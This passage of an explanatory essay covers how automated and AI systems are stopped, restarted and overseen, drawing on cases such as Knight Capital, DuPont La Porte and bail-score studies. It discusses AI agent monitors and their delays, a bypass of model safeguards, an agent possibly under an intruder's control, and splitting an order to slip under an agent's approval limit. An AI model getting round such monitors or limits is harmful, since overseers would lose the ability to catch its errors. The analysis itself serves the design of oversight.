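An immediate halt is the quickest option, but it leaves the account balances wrong. If the program restarts the transfer from the beginning on Monday, it debits another $4,000, and the two accounts then hold a total of $7,000 instead of $11,000. Programmers guard against this by having the program log each step and by giving the transfer a reference number, so that the bank can reject a duplicate.

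Whether finishing the current step is safer than stopping immediately depends on what the designer counted as a step. If the debit alone is a step, the program has already finished it, and the money has left one account without reaching the other. If the whole transfer is a step, the accounts balance, but the caretaker has to let through a payment she may have wanted to stop.

Engineers call the third option a *compensating action*, a new operation that undoes the effect of an earlier one. The program has to keep running, with access to the account, until it has made the correction. It should first check with the second bank how far the transfer got. If it had sent the credit but not yet received the second bank's confirmation, reversing the debit would leave $10,000 in one account and $5,000 in the other, $4,000 too much in total. A reversal also does not erase everything that happened in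 between, such as a rent payment that bounced while the balance was low. Some actions have no good reversal. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells off an investment portfolio before its owner can react, and unwinding those trades is slow, costly and incomplete.

The best option depends on the reason for the stop. For routine maintenance, the agent can finish the transfer. If the broken sensor prompted the payment, the agent should reverse the debit. If an intruder may be controlling the agent, nobody should trust it to do either. The caretaker should halt it immediately, and a person or a separate program should then repair the books using a log that the agent can't change. Perez, drawing on a survey of agent security, notes that many deployed agents lack such transactional safeguards.

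### Fallback modes and why they decay

Correcting the records deals with what the stopped system already did, but someone or something must still do its work. An older controller can take over, such as the thermostat in the office building or the conventional controls of a cooling plant. People can also do the work by hand, or the system can keep running with reduced function.

Cruise defined five "degraded states" for its cars, based on how well a car could still drive. A car with a harmless fault kept working until the end of its shift. One with a tolerable fault completed its trip under stricter limits and then returned for repair. More serious faults made the car pull over, or steer out of the junction on its backup driving system while slowing down. Only a total loss of the main driving system made it stop in its lane. The scheme is sensible, but it works only if the car detects its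 own fault. The car involved in the October 2023 collision was in none of these states beforehand.

A fallback that worked when it was installed may not work years later. People who no longer set the boiler by hand may forget how, the person who knew best may retire, and someone may remove the old thermostat's wiring during a renovation. Demands on the fallback can also grow beyond what it can handle, even if the fallback itself doesn't change. Waymo introduced its confirmation requests early on, when it had fewer cars, and says that they worked well in smaller power cuts, but the December outage was much larger and affected a much larger fleet.

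Written procedures also become less effective over time. Cruise had a playbook for serious incidents, but its staff abandoned it on the night of the collision because, one of them told investigators, it was "too manually intensive". Koopman recommends regular practice and notes that the investigation mentions none. The railway at Lac-Mégantic had rules for securing trains, including a minimum of nine hand brakes for a train of that length, but the Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that it had not trained, tested or supervised its employees well enough in applying those rules.

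The remedy is to use the fallback before anyone needs it. The property company could run the building on the old thermostat for a day each October, when a failure would make the building chilly but wouldn't burst a pipe. A drill should also resemble the real event. Testing one robotaxi's link to its remote operator does little to show what would happen if 600 cars called at once. The engineer who left the oil train at Nantes tested its hand brakes while the air brakes were also on, so he couldn't tell whether the hand brakes would hold the train alone. Drills cost money and can cause accidents, so a chemical plant will hold them less often than an office building.

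### Restarting

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. In March 2019 the American aviation regulator, the FAA, grounded the 737 MAX. Planes already in the air flew on to their destinations, because an airliner has no safe state until it has landed. The plane's later return to service is a useful model for restarting a system after a serious failure.

Investigators found that in both crashes a flight-control program had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. Boeing changed the program to compare two sensors, to act only once each time the readings trigger it, and never to push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. The FAA then checked the changes, including with test flights. It lifted the prohibition in November 2020, after 20 months, on the condition that airlines install the new software, alter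 some wiring, test the sensors and fly each plane without passengers before returning it to service. The FAA also required new pilot training, including time in a simulator. Regulators in other countries made their own decisions, several of them months later.

The order of these stages matters because each one can send the process back to an earlier one. A failed test flight leads to more repairs, and if the repaired fault doesn't explain the crash, the investigation continues. During Waymo's year on the freeways, some part of this process seems to have been too weak. The company restricted its cars, updated the software and returned to the freeways, but its cars then drove into construction zones again. Paoletto reports that the DMV cited these recurrences "despite corrective actions". Either the update missed part of the cause or the tests before the return did not resemble real construction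 sites closely enough. Returning to only a few stretches of freeway, with a low limit on incidents, might have revealed the problem at a smaller scale.

Perez finds that the existing rules for stopping AI systems contain almost nothing about returning them to service, although Anthropic restored its withdrawn models in stages. A deployer can write its own conditions. Before the heating agent returns, someone should replace the sensor, reconcile the two bank accounts and delete the overdue orders from the queue. The agent could then spend two weeks proposing purchases for the caretaker to approve. It would get its purchasing credential back, with a spending limit, only if she had no reason to refuse any of them.

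## What should trigger a stop

The caretaker's decision was easy because she knew the sensor was broken and the orders were therefore wrong. Usually there is only a sign of trouble, such as an odd reading or an alarm that has been wrong before, and someone has to decide whether it justifies a stop.

### Weighing the risk against the cost

In a hypothetical warehouse, an AI system refrigerates $1,000,000 worth of vaccines, which will spoil if the system fails and nobody intervenes. Stopping the system and going back to the old controller, with a technician standing by overnight, costs $5,000 and saves the vaccines.

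Let H be the harm, p the probability that it happens if the system keeps running, and C the cost of stopping. Keeping the system running costs p × H on average, so the warehouse manager should stop it when p × H is greater than C, or p > C/H. Her threshold is 5,000/1,000,000, or 0.5 per cent, so waiting until a failure seems more likely than not would be waiting much too long.

The rule is correct only if stopping is safe. If one changeover in 100 spoils the vaccines, each stop adds an expected cost of $10,000, and the threshold triples to 1.5 per cent.

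It also ignores partial stops. For $1,000, the manager might lock the system into a narrow temperature range and prevent half of the expected harm. If p is 1 per cent, the full stop saves $10,000 on average and costs $5,000, while the lock saves $5,000 and costs $1,000. The full stop is slightly better. If the full stop cost $20,000, it would lose money on average, and the lock would be the right choice.

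The rule also does not allow for waiting, although the manager could first send someone to read a thermometer. Waiting twenty minutes does little harm if the vaccines take hours to warm up, but it is only useful if the reading could change her decision.

The hardest number to find is usually p. When the American government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it cited a demonstrated way around their safeguards. According to Perez, Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and that nobody had shown any harm.

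### When most alarms are false

Suppose the refrigeration is in danger during one hour in 10,000, and a detector catches 95 per cent of dangerous hours but raises an alarm in 1 per cent of safe ones. Over 10,000 hours, or about 14 months, the detector raises an average of 0.95 genuine alarms and about 100 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is genuine is therefore about 0.9 per cent.

Whether the manager should obey such an alarm depends on what a stop costs:

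| | A stop costs $5,000 | A stop costs $20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (C/H) | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance that an alarm is genuine | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Cost of obeying all 101 alarms | $505,000 | $2,020,000 |
| Expected harm prevented | $950,000 | $950,000 |
| Should she stop at every alarm? | Yes | No |

In the case where a stop is less disruptive, the operator should stop the system at every alarm, even though more than 99 per cent of alarms are false. An alarm raises the probability of danger from 0.01 per cent to 0.9 per cent, which is high enough to justify stopping.

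In the more expensive case she shouldn't ignore the alarm, because more evidence may settle whether to stop. If a second detector of the same quality also raises an alarm, the chance of danger rises to about 47 per cent, far above the 2 per cent threshold. But requiring both alarms catches only about 90 per cent of dangerous hours. The calculation also assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently, which two thermometers on the same faulty cable would not.

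### Alarms that people get used to

This arithmetic holds only if the technician treats the hundredth alarm like the first. She gets an alarm about every four days, with about 105 false alarms for every genuine one. After a year she may well silence alarms before checking the vaccines, or without checking them at all. If she ignores half of the alarms, the detector that catches 95 per cent of dangerous hours protects the vaccines in fewer than half of those hours. A cruder detector that catches 70 per cent but rarely gives a false alarm would then be better, provided she still trusts it.

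Before an accident at a DuPont insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, some of the staff attributed gas alarms to repair work. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019), an ice-like plug had blocked a pipe carrying methyl mercaptan, a poisonous chemical, and workers spent days trying to clear it. Their attempts let some of the chemical escape, and the gas detectors raised 32 alarms in the 17 hours before the accident.

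Early on November 15, 2014, the plug cleared, and liquid methyl mercaptan ran into a vent pipe that was not designed for it. Pressure alarms began at 2:51 a.m. Liquid often collected in that pipe. The staff believed it was mostly water, and draining it had lowered the pressure many times before. Somebody, probably the shift supervisor, opened the drain valves, and the escaping chemical killed him. Three gas detectors then raised alarms in the control room. The operator acknowledged them, but he was concentrating on the pressure and later did not remember them.

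The control room took about 40 minutes to understand what was happening. Three more workers died, two of whom had gone in to help their colleagues. Nobody turned off the pump feeding the leak until three hours after the leak began, and the tank stayed connected to the leaking pipes for seven hours.

The 32 earlier alarms had detected real gas in the air. DuPont had even set the detectors to react only at 25 parts per million, well above the legal ceiling of 10. Raising the level further would have reduced the number of alarms without making the plant safer. People take an alarm less seriously when it usually signals nothing harmful, even if it is correct, so the remedy at La Porte was to have fewer leaks. The pressure readings were also correct, but the familiar explanation for them was wrong.

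By the rule above, turning off the pump should have been an easy decision. The unit was not producing anything that night, so a stop would probably have cost very little. The possible harm was several deaths, so even a slight suspicion was enough to justify a stop. But the plant relied on an operator to read the alarm on a screen and pass it on, and the operator's attention was elsewhere. There were no sirens or lights to warn people at the building.

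### When a person is too slow

Even an attentive supervisor needs time to stop an agent. If an agent completes one action every two seconds, and its supervisor needs five minutes to notice a problem, three to decide and two to act, the agent completes 300 more actions before it stops. At an average harm of $20 per action, those actions cause $6,000 of harm.

More generally, an agent that completes r actions per second, each doing harm h, does r × h × T of harm in the T seconds a person takes to stop it. If the company can accept at most L, a person is fast enough only when T is less than L/(r × h). With a limit of $1,000, the supervisor would have 100 seconds but needs 600, so the company has to make the trigger automatic or slow the agent down. If a single action could exceed the limit, the check has to come before the action.

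*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies hazard analysis from older industries to an AI agent that writes software inside the company that developed it. One hazard they identify is a correct stop that comes too late because the decision procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue. They question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay suits the speed of such agents. The agent in the example above would complete 900 actions in that time.

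The monitors that Anthropic and OpenAI had described publicly by then reviewed an agent's session after it ended, so a warning could arrive after a colleague had accepted the agent's code. Anthropic's newer check, which blocks a flagged request before it runs, avoids this delay in the test environments it covers. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they can describe how a stop might come too late but can't estimate how often it does.

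People also lose time looking for evidence they do not need. Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 intrusion before learning who was behind it. According to Perez, OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until four days later, so waiting for that answer would have given the agents four more days.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Financial trading has the longest experience with software that acts faster than its supervisors. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of the trading in listed American shares, prepared new software for August 1, 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a technician failed to install it on one of eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused a signal that had once activated the old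 code. The old code should have stopped sending orders once it had filled a customer's request, but a change in 2005 had disabled the counter it used to do so.

From 212 customer orders, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. The company lost over $460 million.

Between 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's computers sent staff 97 e-mails that named the old code. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the opening, senior employees saw shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced the limit. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, and its figures lagged when trading was heavy.

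Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. On average, these positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, enough to pass the $2 million limit in roughly one second. A person who noticed, decided and acted within a minute would still have let through almost 90,000 trades. Only an automatic trigger could have enforced that limit, and Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

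A manual stop after five minutes would still have prevented most of Knight's trades. Instead, the technicians searched for the cause while the system kept trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too and made things worse. It was already practically certain that the system was malfunctioning, and the harm was growing every second, so they could have stopped it first and diagnosed the fault afterward. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

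### What European trading rules require

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets out requirements for algorithmic trading firms under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets. A firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue. It must also know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, because otherwise it could only cancel everything. It must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

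Cancelling open orders alone would not have saved Knight, because it does not undo completed trades and the faulty server would have kept sending new orders. Two other requirements in RTS 6 fit the case better. The monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds, and Knight averaged about 7,400 trades in that time. A firm must also limit how many times an algorithm may repeat a strategy. At that limit, the system switches off automatically, and only a designated employee may switch it on again. Knight would have reached a limit of 1,000 trades in less than a second.

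The regulation lets each firm set its own limit. A low limit stops more faulty trades but interrupts ordinary trading on a busy day. Firms face the same tradeoff in their automated surveillance for market manipulation, which they must review every year, partly to reduce false alarms and missed cases.

A second regulation, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), requires trading venues to have a kill function in addition to the trading firms' own. A venue must cancel a firm's open orders if the firm asks because it is technically unable to cancel them itself, or if erroneous duplicate orders appear.

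### Thresholds that everyone can see

Exchanges also stop whole markets. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move by a set amount, to give investors time to think. On January 1, 2016, China introduced one for its stock and index futures markets. A 5 per cent change in the main share index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent change ended it for the day.

On January 4, the first trading day, a 5 per cent fall in the index paused trading at 1:12 in the afternoon. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7 per cent. On January 7 the first halt came at 9:42 in the morning and the second at 9:58, after about a minute of renewed trading. BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, reported that the regulator suspended the breaker from the next day and said it had amplified the market's swings. Some observers thought the threshold was too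 low. The same rule would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer.

Another explanation is that the threshold itself prompted investors to sell. An investor who expects trading to halt once the market has fallen 7 per cent has a reason to sell when it has fallen 6 per cent, even if she would otherwise have waited. If many investors do this, they cause the halt they are trying to avoid. Economists call this pull towards the threshold the *magnet effect*.

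In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues used second-by-second data on Chinese index futures to test whether a circuit breaker draws prices toward its threshold. As the index approached the threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones, but a further fall did not become more likely and ordinary volatility did not rise. Investors wanted to trade more, but the supply of offers to trade with them did not grow. In a comparison period without a breaker, which included a movement large enough to have triggered one, being near the same level made no significant difference.

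*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) finds a stronger effect, with volatility rising sharply and trading surging as the threshold nears, both in its model and in the data compared with it. The studies may disagree about volatility partly because Jian and colleagues leave sudden jumps out of their measure and count them separately. Earlier studies of other markets had mixed results, and the Chinese breaker lasted only four trading days. The evidence makes it likely that a known threshold can speed up selling, but not that every breaker does so. Chen and colleagues also find that a breaker can leave investors better or worse off overall.

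Halting the market when volatility, rather than the price, reaches a set level might reduce the problem. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical paper, proposes this trigger and finds that it weakens the pull. Keeping the threshold secret would presumably weaken the pull too, but then investors could not plan for a halt.

The magnet effect occurs only when participants know the threshold and gain by acting before it is reached. People and AI agents can react to a threshold, but the temperature in a vaccine warehouse does not react to an alarm setting. If the property company's agent needs approval for orders above $500, an employee in a hurry may tell it to buy a $900 pump as two orders for parts.

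### Harm that builds up in small steps

A spending limit on single orders can fail even when nobody is trying to get around it. With a limit of $500 per order, an agent could place forty $50 orders and spend $2,000 without being stopped. The simplest remedy is a limit on total spending, such as $1,000 a day, which would stop the agent after the twentieth order.

Totals are harder to define when the steps differ in kind. The agent might read the tenants' payment records, summarize them and e-mail the summary to an outside contractor. It has permission for each step, but together they leak private data. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor for such sequences. The monitor tracks the sensitivity of the data the agent has seen, the power of the tools it has used and whether its actions are reversible, then assigns one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated".

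The monitor then estimates how likely the agent is to reach "violated" within the next few steps. It uses a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the present one. Each of four types of task has its own chain, fitted to records of earlier runs. In communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85 per cent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance stayed below 5 per cent at every level. When the estimate exceeds a chosen threshold, the monitor can block the action, warn the agent or ask a human.

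To build and test the monitor, the researchers ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet 357 times across 40 simulated tasks and set aside 72 runs for the test. The monitor caught 36 of the 38 runs that ended in a violation, on average 3.7 steps before the violation, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 53 per cent of the violations and flagged 38 per cent of the safe runs.

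These figures are less impressive than they look, because nearly all the violations occurred in two types of task. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs contained violations. A rule that flagged every run of these two types, without watching the agent, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full set and raised false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs, which is about as good as the monitor. The test therefore can't show how much of the monitor's performance comes from watching the agent's steps rather than from knowing the type of task.

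The labels also have a weakness, because the classifier detects that the agent sent an e-mail after reading sensitive data but doesn't check what the e-mail said. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that a run could count as a violation even if the agent had carefully removed all the names. They also report that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised. This result follows from their model, in which an agent can never finish its task and stop, and they warn against reading too much into it.

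More than half of the test runs contained a violation, far more than a company would expect in daily use. If only one task in 1,000 contained a violation, and the monitor kept the same error rates, about 0.8 per cent of its alerts would be genuine. That might justify briefly pausing each flagged task so a human can look, but it would hardly justify ending them all.

Triggers can drift, as agents can. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company might gradually weaken its own safeguards through changes that are each sensible at the time. Staff add exceptions to permissions, reviewers get more code to check in the same time, the company adopts a new model but keeps alarm settings suited to the old one, and someone deletes monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Even when it works exactly as designed, the vaccine warehouse's detector has about a two-in-three chance of going six months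 without a genuine alarm, so a manager would be wrong to remove it for that reason.

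## How well people use their power to override

Many triggers only alert a person, who may then overrule the machine. The argument for giving people this power assumes that they notice when the machine is wrong, judge the situation better than it does, have the time and authority to intervene, and then do so. If each of these happens 80 per cent of the time once the earlier ones have, all four happen in only about 41 per cent of the cases where the machine errs.

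Overrides can also replace good decisions with bad ones. Suppose the property company's agent proposes 1,000 orders, 50 of them bad, and the caretaker reviews them all. She rejects 40 of the bad orders, but also 48 of the 950 good ones. Her review raises the number of mistakes from 50 to 58, because she approved 10 bad orders and rejected 48 good ones.

Let e be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that she spoils. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, her overrides help only when c × e is greater than f × (1 − e). In this example, she would have to reject fewer than 40 good orders. If only ten of the 1,000 orders were wrong and she still caught 80 per cent of them, she would have to reject fewer than eight, so a supervisor has to be more selective when the machine is more accurate.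 She could be less selective if accepting a bad order did ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one. In the original example, her overrides would then still help overall if she rejected almost 400 good orders.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two opposite ways, drawn from earlier research, that people can misjudge a machine. One is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available information that it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, when someone fails to act because the system flagged nothing, and errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong recommendation. Complex tasks and time pressure make the bias worse, while having to answer to others for the decision reduces it.

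*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes. Some people prefer human judgement even when they have clear evidence that the algorithm is more accurate. Letting users adjust the algorithm's output slightly can counter this. Researchers have found algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting, where even the best predictor is often wrong. They have found automation bias mostly in cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer.

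A supervisor who judges a system's reliability accurately can still miss an error because her attention has lapsed. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had observers watch a clock hand for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Supervising a system that is nearly always right is a similar task.

### Wrong scores at a child welfare hotline

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of possible child abuse or neglect leads to an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that displays a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflects the predicted chance that a child in the family will be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal is 18 or higher, the tool marks an investigation as mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the report without one.

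The county later discovered that faulty database queries had fed the tool wrong information, often zeros, so it had displayed wrong scores for some families. Doing this as an experiment would have been unethical, but De-Arteaga and colleagues used the accident to compare the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have displayed, in a data set of 11,802 reports running to December 2017.

Workers investigated 66 per cent of all reports that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it marked by mistake. They were better at correcting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The home visits supported their choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated families they investigated, compared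 with 15 per cent of the other families in that range.

This is good evidence that people can correct a machine's errors in real work, but it doesn't show that anyone realised the tool was broken. A worker may have listened to the caller, read the family's file and reached her own view. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. And 57 per cent of the families wrongly marked for mandatory investigation were still investigated, although some may have needed it for other reasons.

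Conditions were also favourable. The workers could look up the correct information in the original records, and they had screened calls for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, a question they cannot answer with their data.

Another study of the same hotline asked how the workers' decisions changed racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues published it in 2022, and the county then sent them corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations for reports where workers had a choice:

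| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The workers' overrides kept the gap from widening, though it ended up only slightly smaller than before the tool. The corrected data also reversed the result on accuracy. The tool alone went from 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the workers in the original analysis to 2 points less accurate in the new one, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

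The hypothetical "tool alone" rule would also mean investigating every child with a high score, or 58 per cent of all the children. The workers investigated a smaller share of both groups. Some of the 17.9-point gap may therefore come from the number of investigations rather than from how the tool ranks children, and a stricter cutoff might have narrowed it.

An algorithm can also correct the people who use it. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm's score reduced unwarranted racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. A low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. Together with the evidence from Allegheny, where workers moderated the tool, this result suggests that workers and algorithms may each catch errors that the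 other makes.

### Bail judges and a risk score

The evidence from bail hearings is much less favourable to overrides. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free until trial, and in many American courts she sees a score from a tool that predicts whether he will miss a court date or be arrested again. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12 per cent of the tool's recommendations to release and 54 per cent of its recommendations to detain.

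A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply because she releases more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80 of every 100 defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores instead. Suppose 16 per cent of the people she released committed misconduct, and 14 per cent of the tool's 80 would have. Her choices then raised the misconduct rate by 2 percentage points.

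Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but the court assigns judges almost at random, so different judges see similar defendants. For each score cutoff, the researchers plotted the misconduct rates of defendants released by stricter and more lenient judges, then extended the trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone below the cutoff. This gives an estimated misconduct rate for everyone below the cutoff, including those who stayed in jail.

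On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool, while the remaining 10 per cent outperformed it in both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing whom to override at random. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90 per cent figure in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

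The better judges had similar politics and years of experience to the others, but far fewer had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They differed from the others in how they used information that the tool lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to vivid cases. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 12 percentage points after they heard a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The better judges showed no such fall.

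One way to tell insight from noise is to train a model to imitate a judge's decisions, using only the facts that the tool also has. If the judge does better than the model, her extra information is helping. The better judges in the city did outperform their models, but the weaker ones did worse than theirs, apparently because they didn't follow their own habits consistently. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes an earlier bail study in which the model also did better than the judges.

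The judges' working conditions made good overrides difficult. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The Allegheny workers could listen to a caller and search a database. These conditions probably explain part of the difference between the studies' results, but not all of it, because the best judges worked under the same conditions as the worst.

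By contrast, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge made better decisions than a risk assessment would have made alone, mainly because the assessment would have required cash bail from more people who would not have been arrested again. The randomised trial covered 1,891 first-arrest cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, and the judge saw the assessment in half of them, chosen at random. Seeing it made the judge agree with it somewhat more often but did not significantly improve the decisions. The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model now well behind the leading ones, and it too was harsher than the judge. They describe these results as interim.

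The two bail studies partly measure different things. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed, so being too strict doesn't lower a tool's measured performance. It does in the study by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who evaluate the recommendations as given. A tool could rank defendants better than most judges and still recommend bail for too many of them. In that case the court should change the tool's cutoff once rather than rely on a judge to correct it one defendant at a time. Whether the judge or the tool does better also depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. In Dane County, the judge was clearly preferable to the assessment only if one unnecessary demand for bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that ends in a new arrest.

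### Pilots who land when they should go around

Unstable landing approaches show how pilots act when their training and authority are not in doubt. An approach is unstable if the plane is, for example, too fast, too steep or not yet set up for landing at a height the airline has fixed, often 1,000 or 500 feet. Airline rules then require a go-around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away to try again. A go-around is a stop rather than an override of a machine, and pilots are often flying by hand, but it isolates the last step, in which a person has to act on a clear trigger.

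Pilots seldom use their power to abandon a landing and go around, even when the approach is unstable. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable and that only about 3 per cent of those end in a go-around.

*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports a survey of 2,340 pilots that sought to find out why. The survey randomly assigned pilots who had recently both landed from an unstable approach and gone around to describe one of the two events. Those who described a landing had rated the risk from the instability at 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 for those who described a go-around. The two groups were equally confident that they could fly a go-around, and they expected similar support from their company. Most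 of those who landed had not felt that they were in danger. However, the events were about three years old on average, and a safe landing may have made the approach seem less risky in memory.

The pilots may sometimes have been right to land. Many considered the criteria unrealistic, and going around can also be dangerous. Crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. The 3 per cent figure therefore reflects both failures to act and disagreement with the criteria. But pilots who had landed tended to agree afterwards that they should not have, and a couple of airlines reported compliance close to 100 per cent, which suggests that management can change the habit.

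The 3 per cent figure rests on data from 2011 or earlier. AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) still cites 3 to 5 per cent, but from historical data, so it doesn't establish the current rate. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (August 2026) warned that British data showed an increase in such landings. It reported that the risk of a later adverse event, usually a hard or long landing or a tail strike, was 80 to 100 times higher when pilots landed from an unstable approach, but it gave no comparable figure for going around.

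The regulator calls the practice "insidious" because most of these landings are uneventful. Each safe landing looks like proof that the rule was too cautious. A caretaker who approves a doubtful order and hears no complaint likewise concludes that caution was unnecessary.

### Approving an agent's requests all day

In the hotline and bail studies, the tools gave a person one score per case. An AI agent may instead ask its user to approve many actions in a row, each with a plausible explanation. *Approval fatigue* is the habit of approving such requests without reading them properly, because there are so many and nearly all are harmless. It combines automation bias with the loss of attention that Mackworth measured, and resembles the effect of frequent false alarms on a technician.

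Suppose the heating agent asks for approval 200 times a day and the caretaker needs 30 seconds to check a request properly. Checking them all would take 100 minutes. If she has 20 minutes, she can check 40 and has to approve the other 160 unchecked, though these will also be recorded as approved by a human. If two of each day's requests are bad and she can't tell in advance which, she will catch one every two and a half days on average.

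If the agent asked only about payments above $200 and messages to new recipients, there might be 20 requests a day, which she could check in ten minutes. She would catch the bad actions that meet those conditions but no others. The company therefore needs another safeguard, such as a daily spending limit, for the actions the agent no longer asks about.

Staufer and colleagues' index of 30 agents records which ones ask for confirmation, but not how often users approve the requests without scrutiny. The older studies offer only partial guidance. The Allegheny tool gave no reasons for its scores, and De-Arteaga and colleagues thought that reasons might have exposed the fault or might have discouraged workers from checking the records themselves. An agent's explanations could have either effect. A person supervising an agent may also be reading a summary that the agent wrote, whereas the hotline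 workers had records that did not depend on the tool.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a human to oversee them. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that, on the available evidence, people cannot reliably provide the oversight required. He considers the policies worse than useless because they make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He wants agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review.

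The usual reply is that organisations can design and test oversight, and that bad results often come from bad arrangements. De-Arteaga and colleagues had drawn this lesson from Allegheny two years earlier. They warned against full automation and wanted designers to make it easier for people to spot a machine's mistakes. In the bail study, most judges' results support Green's doubts, but the best tenth did better using the tool than the tool would have done alone.

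The two positions overlap, since Green also accepts oversight that an agency has shown to work. They differ over who has to prove what, and the evidence since 2022 supports Green's view that the burden belongs on the agency. Results vary so much between a hotline and a bail court, and between judges in the same court, that a rule requiring only "a human in the loop" gives little indication of whether errors will be caught.

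### The moral crumple zone

An override that rarely works still gives the organisation somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a *moral crumple zone* in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may absorb the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447.

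The caretaker with 200 requests a day is in this position. If one of the 160 requests she could not check empties the repair account, the log will record her approval but not that the company gave her 20 minutes to do 100 minutes of work.

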